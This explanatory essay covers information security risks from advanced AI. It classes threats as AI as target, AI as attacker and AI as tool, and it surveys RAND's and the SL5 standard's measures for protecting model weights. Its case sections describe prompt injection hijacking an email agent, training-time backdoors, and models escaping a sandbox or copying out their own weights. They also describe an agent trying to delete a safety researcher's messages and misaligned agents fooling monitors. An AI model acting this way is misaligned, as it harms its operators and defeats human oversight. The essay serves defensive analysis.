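# Three classes of information security risk from transformative AI

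## What information security protects and what advanced AI changes

Information security means protecting information, and the computers that hold it, from anyone who would read, alter or disable them without permission. Banks, hospitals and armies have done this for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates the work in three ways: people may steal or tamper with AI systems, AI systems may act against those who run them, and attackers may use AI against other people's computers. Most of the vocabulary for describing these risks is older than the current generation of AI.

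### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort what they protect into three categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US Congress's 2014 definition of these terms is in the U.S. Code, under *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and includes authenticity, the assurance that something comes from where it appears to come from. Availability means that people entitled to use the information can get it reliably and on time.

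Google lost confidentiality through an employee. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in May 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began taking files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. He took thousands of pages about the hardware and software platform that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets. *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood. Miller (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex that Ding was sentenced to one year in prison less a day, and MLex's *Former Google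 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he is appealing. Google lost confidentiality when the files left the company, regardless of who read them or whom Ding expected to benefit, and even though it still had all of them.

The integrity example comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Early on May 14, 2025, its chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, as reported in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of a user's own words. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said somebody had bypassed its review process for such changes. This is xAI's account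 of its own failure, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, editing the instructions was enough to change Grok's behaviour, without retraining the model or breaking into anything.

A company can lose some availability while cleaning up after another kind of attack, not only when an attacker knocks its website offline. In May 2026, malicious code in a package from TanStack, an outside software library, reached the devices of two OpenAI employees. The attackers got limited access to internal source code and stole a small amount of credential material, such as passwords and keys, but altered no code, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*. OpenAI replaced the certificates it uses to sign its apps. A signing certificate lets a computer check who made a program, so someone who steals one can make a fake program appear genuine. OpenAI had the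 same concern in March, when a tampered version of another outside library ran inside the process that signs its Mac apps, according to its *Axios developer tool compromise* (2026).

Replacing a certificate can make an app temporarily unavailable to some users. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) warned that once the old certificate lapsed on June 12, macOS would block new downloads and launches of any app that carried it. Users who hadn't updated by then would be unable to use the app until they did. OpenAI gave up a little availability to protect authenticity, and most security decisions involve some trade-off of this sort.

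### A threat model for a company that trains a large model

A company needs a threat model to decide what to defend first and against whom, because the three headings don't cover this. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model as an account of the possible attackers, their capabilities and their objectives. The US standards agency NIST defines *threat modeling* slightly more broadly, to include the defender's side. In practice, four entries cover most of a threat model: the asset, the adversary, the access the adversary has or can get, and the consequence if the attack works.

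Here is one such model for a frontier developer, that is, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

| Part | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What is worth protecting? | The weights of the newest model |
| Adversary | Who wants it? | An employee whom a competitor is recruiting |
| Access | What can that person reach? | A work account that can read the storage where the weights sit |
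| Consequence | What follows from success? | The competitor runs the model without paying to train it, and can retrain it to drop its restrictions |

The asset to protect is the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software turns the words into numbers and uses layers of weights to compute an answer. The weights often begin as random values, and the developer's software adjusts them bit by bit as the model is trained on an enormous body of text, for instance by predicting that "years" follows "four score and seven". Because the abilities are stored in the weights and not in a separate file of rules, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

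Rescorla puts the cost of initial training in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while further training of a finished model, called fine-tuning, is relatively cheap. The last row of the table has two halves because a thief avoids the cost of initial training and can then afford to change what the model will agree to do. Some developers publish their weights. The confidentiality of these "open-weight" models' weights no longer needs protecting, but their integrity does, since people who download a model want the one its maker released. As of July 2026, Rescorla noted, all of the most capable models were closed.

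The adversary in the table is an insider, someone who, like Ding, misuses access already granted. An outsider has no authorised access and must get in another way, by tricking an employee or exploiting a flaw in software. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which have no fix when someone first finds or uses them. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisers were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, explains that the name refers to the zero days the software's maker has had to repair the flaw. Diligent updating does not help against a zero-day because there is no update to install, but a defender can still control how far an intruder gets after breaking in.

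That is one purpose of least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. With it, the employee in the table might never have had an account that could read the weights. If the job required access, the account might have let the employee run the model but not copy the file. An executive order from President Biden, which appears in the U.S. Code just before the definition of information security, extends the rule under the name "zero trust". Under zero trust, designers assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably already happened, and they apply least privilege to every decision about access.

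Changing one row of the table can change the whole defence. Suppose the adversary is an outsider with a zero-day. The asset and the consequence stay the same, but background checks on staff are useless and the number of machines that face the internet matters a great deal. Or suppose the employee wants to alter the weights rather than copy them. Then the company has an integrity problem, which an alarm for large outgoing files won't detect. One company therefore needs several threat models, and an AI company needs more than most. Rescorla counts five kinds of party in a typical AI deployment: the provider of the model, the sources of its training data, the customers, the outside data that customers feed in, and the outside systems that the model contacts. A problem with any of them can compromise the whole deployment.

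### Agents and sandboxes

A model by itself only turns input into output. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An ordinary program, called the wrapper, connects the model to the tools. It sends the model the user's request along with a list of the available tools and what each does. If the model's reply names a tool, the wrapper runs that tool and sends the result back to the model, typically without showing the user. This repeats until the model produces a normal answer.

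Rescorla gives the example of an agent that books meetings. When a user asks for a meeting with Alice and Bob, the model calls one tool to find when both are free and another to create the invitation, then reports that the meeting is in the calendar. Adding a third tool takes almost no work, because each tool comes with its own description and the model can usually figure out how to use it. Some tools are very broad, such as one that runs commands on the user's computer. It can do almost anything the user can do, which makes it hard to judge whether giving it to the model is safe.

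Least privilege already applies to AI agents. The definition in NIST's *least privilege* covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", and an agent is such a process. A booking agent, for example, needs access to the user's calendar but not to their email or saved passwords.

A second way to limit an agent is to run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate what runs inside it from other systems. Bengio and colleagues mention two common restrictions, on internet access and on which files the agent may touch. Both make an agent less useful, because people use agents largely for their ability to reach outside resources. An agent with no internet connection, for example, can't look anything up online. Whoever sets up a sandbox therefore usually has to decide what access to allow.

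These limits matter more for agents than for ordinary programs because an agent's behaviour is harder to predict. Programmers make mistakes that create security flaws, but under normal use conventional software mostly follows the rules they wrote. Developers train an AI model toward certain behaviour, and the training is never perfect. Rescorla points out that a model may respond badly to an input very close to ones it handled well in training, and that many models respond differently when a user repeats the same prompt. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for a calculator. Rescorla says the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave at some point and to limit the damage it can do.

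By a common convention, AI "safety" covers misbehaviour with no attacker involved, and AI "security" covers misbehaviour that an attacker provokes. Rescorla calls the line blurry. The distinction hardly matters to the person who decides what an agent may access, because the same restriction would prevent the agent from deleting a database whether the cause was a hostile message or something no one can identify. But misbehaviour without an attacker is awkward to fit into a threat model, because if no outsider was involved and no employee misused an account, the only candidate left to list as the adversary is the company's own software.

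### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offered that comparison as a rough definition (his wording allows for an even larger effect) and then a more detailed one, under which AI qualifies if it fits at least one of three descriptions:

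- It could do everything human scientists need to do, without their help, to develop a technology that people later credit with driving a transition on that scale.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

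Karnofsky conceded that the longer definition is still far from precise and that neither definition strictly implies the other. He put the chance of such AI arriving within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more.

Karnofsky's standard for transformative AI is higher than the everyday word "transformative" suggests. Muehlhauser complained in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) discusses common claims about AI transforming organisations, including comparisons with electricity, and places those effects far short of Karnofsky's standard.

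An AI system could be transformative if it sped up a few important sciences enough, even if it were poor at much else and did not resemble a human mind. It would not need to be artificial general intelligence, which, on the definition Karnofsky used, would match a human at any intellectual task. Nor would it need to be superintelligence, which would greatly exceed humans in virtually every field.

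Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, a developer also cannot test whether a finished model qualifies. People may settle only in hindsight whether a technology drove a second industrial revolution, but a company has to decide how well to guard a model while still training it.

AI changes the threat model above in three ways. The weights, a single file, become worth a state's effort to steal, so the adversary row must include intelligence services as well as disloyal employees. Software with insider access can choose its own actions, so the access row must list programs as well as people. Skilled attack work, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software, takes little effort to repeat against one target after another, which lengthens the list of adversaries for every organisation that runs a computer, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

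## How the three classes are told apart

Two questions are enough to classify most security problems that involve AI. The first is whether the adversary is a person or an AI system. The second is whether the AI system is the target of the attack, the attacker, or a tool used by a human attacker. The answers give three classes: AI as target, AI as attacker and AI as tool.

The three classes differ in the role the AI plays. If a spy copies a model's weights, the AI is the target. If a coding agent deletes a company's database without being told to, the AI is the attacker. If a criminal uses a model to search a hospital's software for flaws, the AI is a tool. The scheme leaves out ordinary computer crimes, such as breaking into the hospital's computers without any help from AI.

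| | AI as target | AI as attacker | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | People: disloyal employees, criminals, competitors, states | A misaligned AI, one whose goals or actions depart from what its developer or user intended | People who attack with the help of an AI model |
| Asset | Weights, algorithms, training data, and the behaviour of deployed systems | The systems the agent works in, including code, computing power and its own weights | Anyone's computers and data |
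| Starting access | None for an outsider, a work account for an insider, a chat window for a customer | Whatever accounts and tools its operator gave it | A rented, downloaded or stolen model, and usually no access to the victim |
| Who bears the harm | The developer, its customers, and anyone a thief attacks with the model | Whoever runs the agent, and outsiders if it gets loose | The victims, most of whom have nothing to do with AI |
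| Who must do the security work | The developer, its suppliers, and companies that deploy the model | Whoever runs the agent, often the developer itself | Software makers, every organisation that runs computers, and developers so far as they can refuse misuse |

In practice, access is the most useful way to tell the three classes apart. An outside thief has to break in, so a company can spend its money on keeping people out, whereas an AI agent already has a login, so the company has to worry about what that login permits. Developers' incentives also differ between the classes. A developer has a commercial reason to guard its model weights, because it loses its own investment if they are stolen. It loses far less when a criminal uses its model against a hospital.

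### Whether a misaligned model counts as an adversary

Many security specialists would not count the class in the middle column as security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) follows the convention of reserving "security" for intentional attacks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, groups attacks on AI with harmful uses of AI. It puts unintentional failures under reliability because it treats threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that used a decoy to measure attacks on exposed AI servers, also divides AI security into three classes, but they are attacks with AI, defence with AI and attacks against AI.

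The argument from quality assurance is reasonable as long as failures are roughly random, because engineers can then test a system many times, count the failures and decide whether the rate is tolerable. But a capable agent's failures may not be random. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used an unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. Once software can look for a way around whatever is stopping it, its operator has to plan against it much as one plans against a burglar.

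Some people who work on security already treat AI models as potential insider threats. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that several concepts from managing human insiders also apply to AI insiders, while conceding that human insiders remain hard to manage after decades of effort. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart says that companies need to treat the AIs in their data centres as a new type of insider threat. Neither position requires a model to have intentions like a person's. "Adversary" in the table is a role in the defender's planning, and a model can fill it regardless of its internal states.

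### How published divisions compare

The closest match is in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, a survey of the field by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving. Chaver names three categories: securing AI and computing power from bad human actors, securing systems and computing power from rogue AI, and responding to AI's cyber capabilities. Chaver does not claim to have invented these categories, and parts of the scheme are older.

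Chaver's boundaries also differ slightly. The survey puts controls on who may use a model, such as identity checks on customers, under protecting AI from bad actors, which fits Chaver's definition of security as preventing unauthorised use. But a terrorist who gets past those checks and attacks a power grid with the model's help is using AI as a tool. Chaver's category for responding to AI's cyber capabilities includes "epistemic security", such as watermarks on AI-generated material, where the attacker targets people's beliefs and may never touch their computers. The survey leaves out work that relies on heavy machine learning research, so its treatment of rogue AI covers containing a misaligned model but not training a better-behaved one.

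In a post that the EA Forum's *Information security* dates to May 2, 2022, Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security team, and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, wrote mainly about AI as a target. They expected states to try to steal artificial general intelligence, or the research leading to it, once they saw its military and economic value. Theft would give the technology to less cautious developers and push more careful ones to hurry. They doubted that ordinary security would be enough, because the systems were so sprawling. The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 31 authors, and each researcher and developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the models. The kernel of the Linux operating system alone has more than 20 million lines of code. Their list of likely targets included developers, chip and software suppliers, and even governance researchers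 who might hold strategic information.

Their post mentions the other two classes only in passing. They say that code-writing models might serve as hacking tools, but only as a reason why a state would want to steal one. They also warn that anyone who puts a code-writing model of uncertain abilities in a software container and assumes that is enough is not thinking like a security engineer. This warning treats AI as the attacker, but they offer it as a lesson for alignment researchers, not as a job for the security team. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish described a core problem of the 2022 post as securing companies against the attention of state actors. By April 2024 he was discussing hackers and AI exfiltration as separate problems, judging by the topics listed for his AXRP podcast interview, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024).

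A research agenda on existential cybersecurity risks, posted to the EA Forum in 2023 as brainstorming, was much broader and covered ten risks. These included loss of control over sensitive AI data such as weights, failure to contain an advanced misaligned model, disruption of a model's development (by corrupting its training data, for instance) and unauthorised use of large computing clusters. The agenda therefore covered AI as both target and attacker. On AI as tool, it dealt mostly with misinformation and impersonation, and did not list people using AI to break into ordinary software as a separate risk. It also included items that don't fit well into any of the three classes, such as failures of AI in control of weapons.

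The agenda sorted risks by what goes wrong, while the three-class scheme sorts them first by who causes the harm. The agenda's author sorted them by harm because a sufficiently capable misaligned AI or a malicious human could in theory cause any of the ten. In 2023 the author thought that only people could yet cause the loss of sensitive data, and that misuse was the more persistent danger because misaligned models, unlike malicious people, rarely tried to be discreet. A list of harms stays the same when a new kind of adversary appears, but a security team can't use it to decide whether to vet job applicants or restrict an agent's tools.

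Anthropic's statement of August 31, 2026 describes the company's own exposure. Anthropic added two risks to what it called the usual ones, theft of intellectual property or of weights: its own models hacking out of its systems, and attackers using its models or other companies' models against those systems. The list includes all three classes, but Anthropic is the victim in each. It leaves out tampering with a model without stealing it, and attacks on outsiders such as hospitals. The same post describes filters that stop released models from writing malware, so outsiders are missing because the passage is about the company's own defences. Still, a government that borrowed the list would leave out most of the people whom AI-assisted attackers can harm.

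### Cases that cross the boundaries

Real attacks often include steps from more than one class, so the scheme works poorly on whole incidents. It works if one classifies each step separately, by whose purpose that step serves.

**A hijacked agent.** Suppose an agent summarises a user's email, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions that make the agent forward the whole mailbox. Rescorla gives a similar example. Hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads is called prompt injection. The adversary here is a person, because the agent is carrying out the stranger's purpose, even though it looks to the user as though the agent has turned against them. The stranger first subverts the agent (AI as target) and then uses it against its owner (AI as tool). The problem is better filed under AI as target, because that is the step where a defender can intervene.

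For much the same reason, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) avoids sorting threats to agents into internal and external ones. A malicious document can enter from outside, corrupt the agent's reasoning, stay in its memory and only later trigger a forbidden action. The paper instead records where in the system a threat appears, which trust boundary it crosses and which security property it violates. This is more precise for someone repairing an agent, but less useful for deciding which organisation should worry about the threat.

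Rescorla also mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who works on safety and alignment. No outside attacker was involved, so this case belongs to the class "AI as attacker". A log of the agent's actions might look much the same if an outsider had manipulated the agent, and an investigator would have to find out what the agent had been reading to tell the two cases apart. The classes are therefore more useful for planning than for the first hour of an emergency.

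**A bribed employee with a helpful model.** A competitor pays an engineer to copy a developer's weights, and the engineer has the company's own coding agent find the files and write the script. This is AI as target, because the adversary is a person and the asset is an AI model. The agent makes the engineer faster or more skilled, but the plan is still a human one. The defence does change, because the company now has to monitor the engineer's agents as well as the engineer.

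*Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a companion piece to Chaver's survey, describes a variant that is harder to classify, in which an insider adds a backdoor during training so that a secret password changes the model's behaviour after customers have put it into critical systems. The tampering falls in the AI-as-target class. When the model later acts against the people running it, it resembles a misaligned model, but it is serving the insider, possibly years after the insider has left. Until someone finds the backdoor, nobody can tell which class the behaviour belongs to.

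When someone steals a model and uses it for attacks, the theft and the attacks belong to different classes. The theft is AI as target, and the developer is both the victim and the party that should have prevented it. If the thief then uses the model to break into a bank, that is AI as tool, and the bank has to defend itself. The theft makes the second problem worse. According to *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, developers' checks on misuse all run while they are serving a model to customers over the internet. Once someone has taken the weights, the only remaining restraint is the model's training, which people have repeatedly found ways to override. A developer's security therefore also benefits strangers who never paid for it. If the attacker downloads an open-weight model instead, there is no theft, but the bank still has to defend itself.

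A model might also copy its own weights to an outside computer. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* lists this next to theft by terrorists and states, because the asset is the same. Classified by purpose, it is a case of AI as attacker. Some defences work against both spies and models. In its August statement, Anthropic reported, among other measures, setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights.

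**An escaped agent.** An agent that leaves its developer's systems and breaks into another company's is the attacker throughout, but its starting access differs between the two companies. It was an insider with credentials at the developer but is an outsider without them at the other company, where it may be impossible to distinguish from a human criminal using AI as a tool. The 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI's models, raised this problem. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, calls the difference between security from insiders and security from outsiders really important, and is puzzled that security people don't seem to give it the same weight. With an escaped agent, the developer needs security from insiders while the victim needs security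 from outsiders, both against the same agent.

Another organisation may also be involved. In three incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models reached real computer systems from a test environment. An outside organisation had misconfigured the environment and left it open to the internet, so the models did not have to break out. In these incidents, the table's entry for who must do the work, "whoever runs the agent", covers two organisations, and each could have assumed that the other had checked.

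### The objection about deployed systems

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make models misbehave, object to the focus on model theft. Harriet Farlow, who founded the Australian company Mileva Security Labs and used to work in Australian signals intelligence, explains this objection in a draft post, *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* (2026). She has come across three meanings of "AI security": protecting AI systems from outside threats, using AI for attack or defence, and protecting frontier developers so that other states can't steal their models. She writes that people in AI safety mostly mean protecting the developers.

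Farlow argues that securing the company is different from securing the technology. If hackers steal medical records through a flaw in ordinary code, engineers can patch the code. If they extract the records from a model that retained them, there may be no line of code to fix, and the operator may have to retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or accept the risk. Better security at OpenAI would not help a clinic with that problem. She also worries about politics. In the 1990s, governments pressed for backdoors in encryption in the name of national security, and criminals could have used those backdoors too. If states come to see AI as a strategic asset, she expects pressure to deploy it faster and to put advantage over rivals ahead of robustness.

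The technical half of this has good support. In *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, Gleave and McLean (2023) pointed out that even game-playing systems far better than any human were highly vulnerable to opponents who set out to exploit them, and concluded that transformative AI would probably be exploitable too. Three years later, Rescorla wrote that nobody knows how to secure agents completely.

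Attackers may not usually bother with such methods. *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2023) compared the field to code-breaking research in the 1990s, when mathematical attacks made good academic papers, and predicted that insecure software would be the likely way into most machine learning systems. Companies have since given agents access to their email and files. An attacker who can get results by writing a persuasive message needs little mathematics, so the prediction is weaker for agents than for the image classifiers studied in much of the earlier research.

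The three-class scheme can hold Farlow's problem without a new column. It belongs under AI as target, where the asset is the behaviour of a deployed system, the adversary is anyone who can put text in front of it, and the harm falls on the organisation using it and that organisation's customers. Her first and third meanings both fall into this class. This grouping is a problem because a developer protects weights by keeping strangers away from them, whereas a customer-service agent has to read what strangers send. A government could pay to protect weights and believe that it had also dealt with the risk to deployed agents.

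Classifying susceptibility to crafted input under AI as target also obscures its role in the other two classes. A criminal can exploit it to get a model to help with an attack, which is AI as tool. A misaligned agent might exploit it to fool a second model meant to monitor it, which is AI as attacker. Because the classes are organized around adversaries, a flaw that all the adversaries can use does not fit neatly into any one class. Gleave and McLean argue that exploitability would make a wide variety of proposals for aligning AI fail.

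It is harder to tell whether attention has gone to the wrong place. Farlow relies on her own experience and gives no count of people or money. Chaver tried to count, and judged red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to be better resourced than the protection of weights. Their views differ partly because Chaver was looking for neglected work on catastrophic risks, while Farlow has in mind the millions of organisations about to install AI systems. A well-staffed red team at a frontier developer may never see the software that one of those organisations has built around the model.

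Experts also disagree about who should secure that software. One respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, objected to the consensus that developers are primarily responsible. The respondent argued that the vulnerability lies in the AI system, not the model, so managing its security is part of deployment. Another comment was that models process every prompt the same way, whether it comes from an administrator or a user, so only safeguards outside the model can help. If so, much of the work falls to deployers, many of whom have no AI specialists. The median expert rated the users of AI systems, who usually control neither the model nor the software around it, as highly vulnerable.

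## Theft of model weights by people

A developer can't undo the theft of a model's weights. A company can change a stolen password, and OpenAI could replace its signing certificates after the attack of May 2026, but a stolen copy of a model keeps all its abilities even if the developer trains a better one. The developer can't recall the copy, update it or switch it off. The developer's checks on misuse work only on its own service, so the thief can use the model without them.

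Much of the discussion of this problem uses a framework from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by RAND, a US research organisation that has long worked on national security. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier developers. It focuses on weights partly because stealing them spares a thief the data, computing power and research that training requires. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which they might be able to work out from the weights, and computers to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words).

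RAND also thought weights were easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and few of the people who work with the model need to read the whole file.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers listed 38 "attack vectors", or routes by which someone might get at the weights, and sorted them into nine groups. They included a route if they found evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public.

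| Group | Routes | What the group covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, from ones the victim never got round to fixing to a large private stock of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, guessing passwords, using exposed logins, widening limited access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Flaws or deliberate backdoors in the system that checks who may enter |
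| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Misconfigured systems, poorly guarded extra copies, weaker ways of logging in |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, and copying a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reaching disconnected networks, reading a computer's stray signals |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
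| Supply chain | 3 | Purchased equipment, outside code, and vendors that hold sensitive information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, and getting one's own candidate hired |

Many of these routes are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The break-in at the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, and a fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

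An attacker needs only one route, so strong defenses against one group of routes do not make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with excellent software security may still lose its weights through a bribed engineer or a copy that somebody made for convenience and forgot.

RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores are rough, because most experts commented on only a minority of the routes and the imagined victim was an average technology company with ordinary defences. Each score also describes a single operation, so it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. For example, if each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will work is 89 percent.

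The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, physical intrusion and what the leading states can do, the three areas that matter most for a valuable model. RAND suspected its estimates were too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

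### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on their money, skill, staff and existing access. Attackers in each category can do everything that those in lower categories can. The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these categories, so a system at SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker. For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system with the minimum measures it thinks the level requires, in addition to those from the levels below.

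| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Least privilege, multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, tracking of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that hinder copying, an insider threat programme |
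| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, checks on investors |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely disconnected network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

SL1 and SL2 consist of good ordinary security practices, and the experts largely agreed on what they should include. SL2 does not address insider threats at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

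The main change at SL3 is that the defender assumes the attacker already has some unexpected advantage, such as a staff account or a zero-day. Fewer people are allowed access to the weights, and they must use software that lets them run the model but not copy them. OC3 covers attackers as different as disgruntled employees and criminal gangs. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same.

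At SL4, the defender builds the most critical protections into hardware rather than trusting software to provide them. One of these protections is confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine even while working on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a strategic next step, although the technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. SL4 is also much less convenient than the lower levels. It requires a security team that other departments can't overrule and an organisation that puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals.

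The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently failed one time in ten, two layers would both fail one time in a hundred and four would all fail one time in ten thousand. Real layers are seldom that independent. For example, a single administrator may have the keys to several of them.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. It says that systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system thwarts most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it. The SL5 benchmark also has a large gap, because it keeps weights on a disconnected network "except for production use", which covers the service that customers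 reach over the internet and that developers earn their money from.

### The SL5 standard of 2026

A later proposal partly avoids this problem by assuming a different use for the model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft published in March 2026 by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from frontier developers. It assumes a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. Such a company may earn more by using its most valuable model for internal research than by using it to serve customers, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet.

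They also quantify the OC5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years to plan, so this first version focuses on measures that a company can't add quickly. It adds to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, so companies that already use the catalogue don't have to start again.

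The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, the SL5 network, has no connection to any external network, though it may link several buildings over encrypted lines. Each line needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one device does not expose the traffic. The inner zone consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and the machines that must read their weights. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code there interactively. Research experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave in confined environments, so researchers can try things quickly without putting untested code next to the weights.

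Staff have one of five tiers of access. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must go in pairs. These areas follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and no wireless devices.

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers more than RAND's report, which dealt only with theft and copying of weights. It also covers a developer's research, software, model inputs and model outputs, and is meant to preserve integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues mention misaligned models that try to copy themselves out, and say that many of the same defences would help, but they leave measures specific to that threat for later versions.

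For some of the requirements, no finished product exists. The chips that run AI models should be able to hide the weights from their host computer, even if an attacker controls it. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the draft, this protection depends partly on a separate general-purpose processor, and the commercial threat models for such chips exclude physical attacks. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chipmakers while the chips are still being designed, because nobody can add such features afterwards.

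The draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough, given that private companies can't vet staff as a government can. It also leaves open whether any long-distance line can be safe from a leading state. If none can, a company would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted disks, and it might be unable to train one model across several sites.

### How long it takes to copy a model

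The most distinctive defence in the draft is a cap on how fast data can leave a weight enclave. Hardware enforces the cap, so it holds even if an intruder controls all the software and nobody has noticed. The time it takes to copy a model through such a limit is

t = 8Pb/r

where t is the time in seconds, P is the number of parameters (the individual weights), b is the number of bytes that each one occupies, and r is the outgoing data rate in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits.

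The speed of the outgoing connection affects whether a security team can detect a theft of model weights in time to stop it. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 1 byte each, a size assumed for easy arithmetic, takes up 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, takes about 13 minutes, so the theft could be over before anyone has read the alarm. At 1 megabit per second, copying takes about 93 days, during which the security team could notice the steady outgoing traffic.

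The cap is practical only if the model's useful output is far smaller than the model itself, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state openly. One megabit per second carries roughly 20,000 English words a second, enough for about 400 simultaneous answers at 50 words a second each. That might suit a research group but would be far too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. To save capacity, the draft suggests discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside carry it out.

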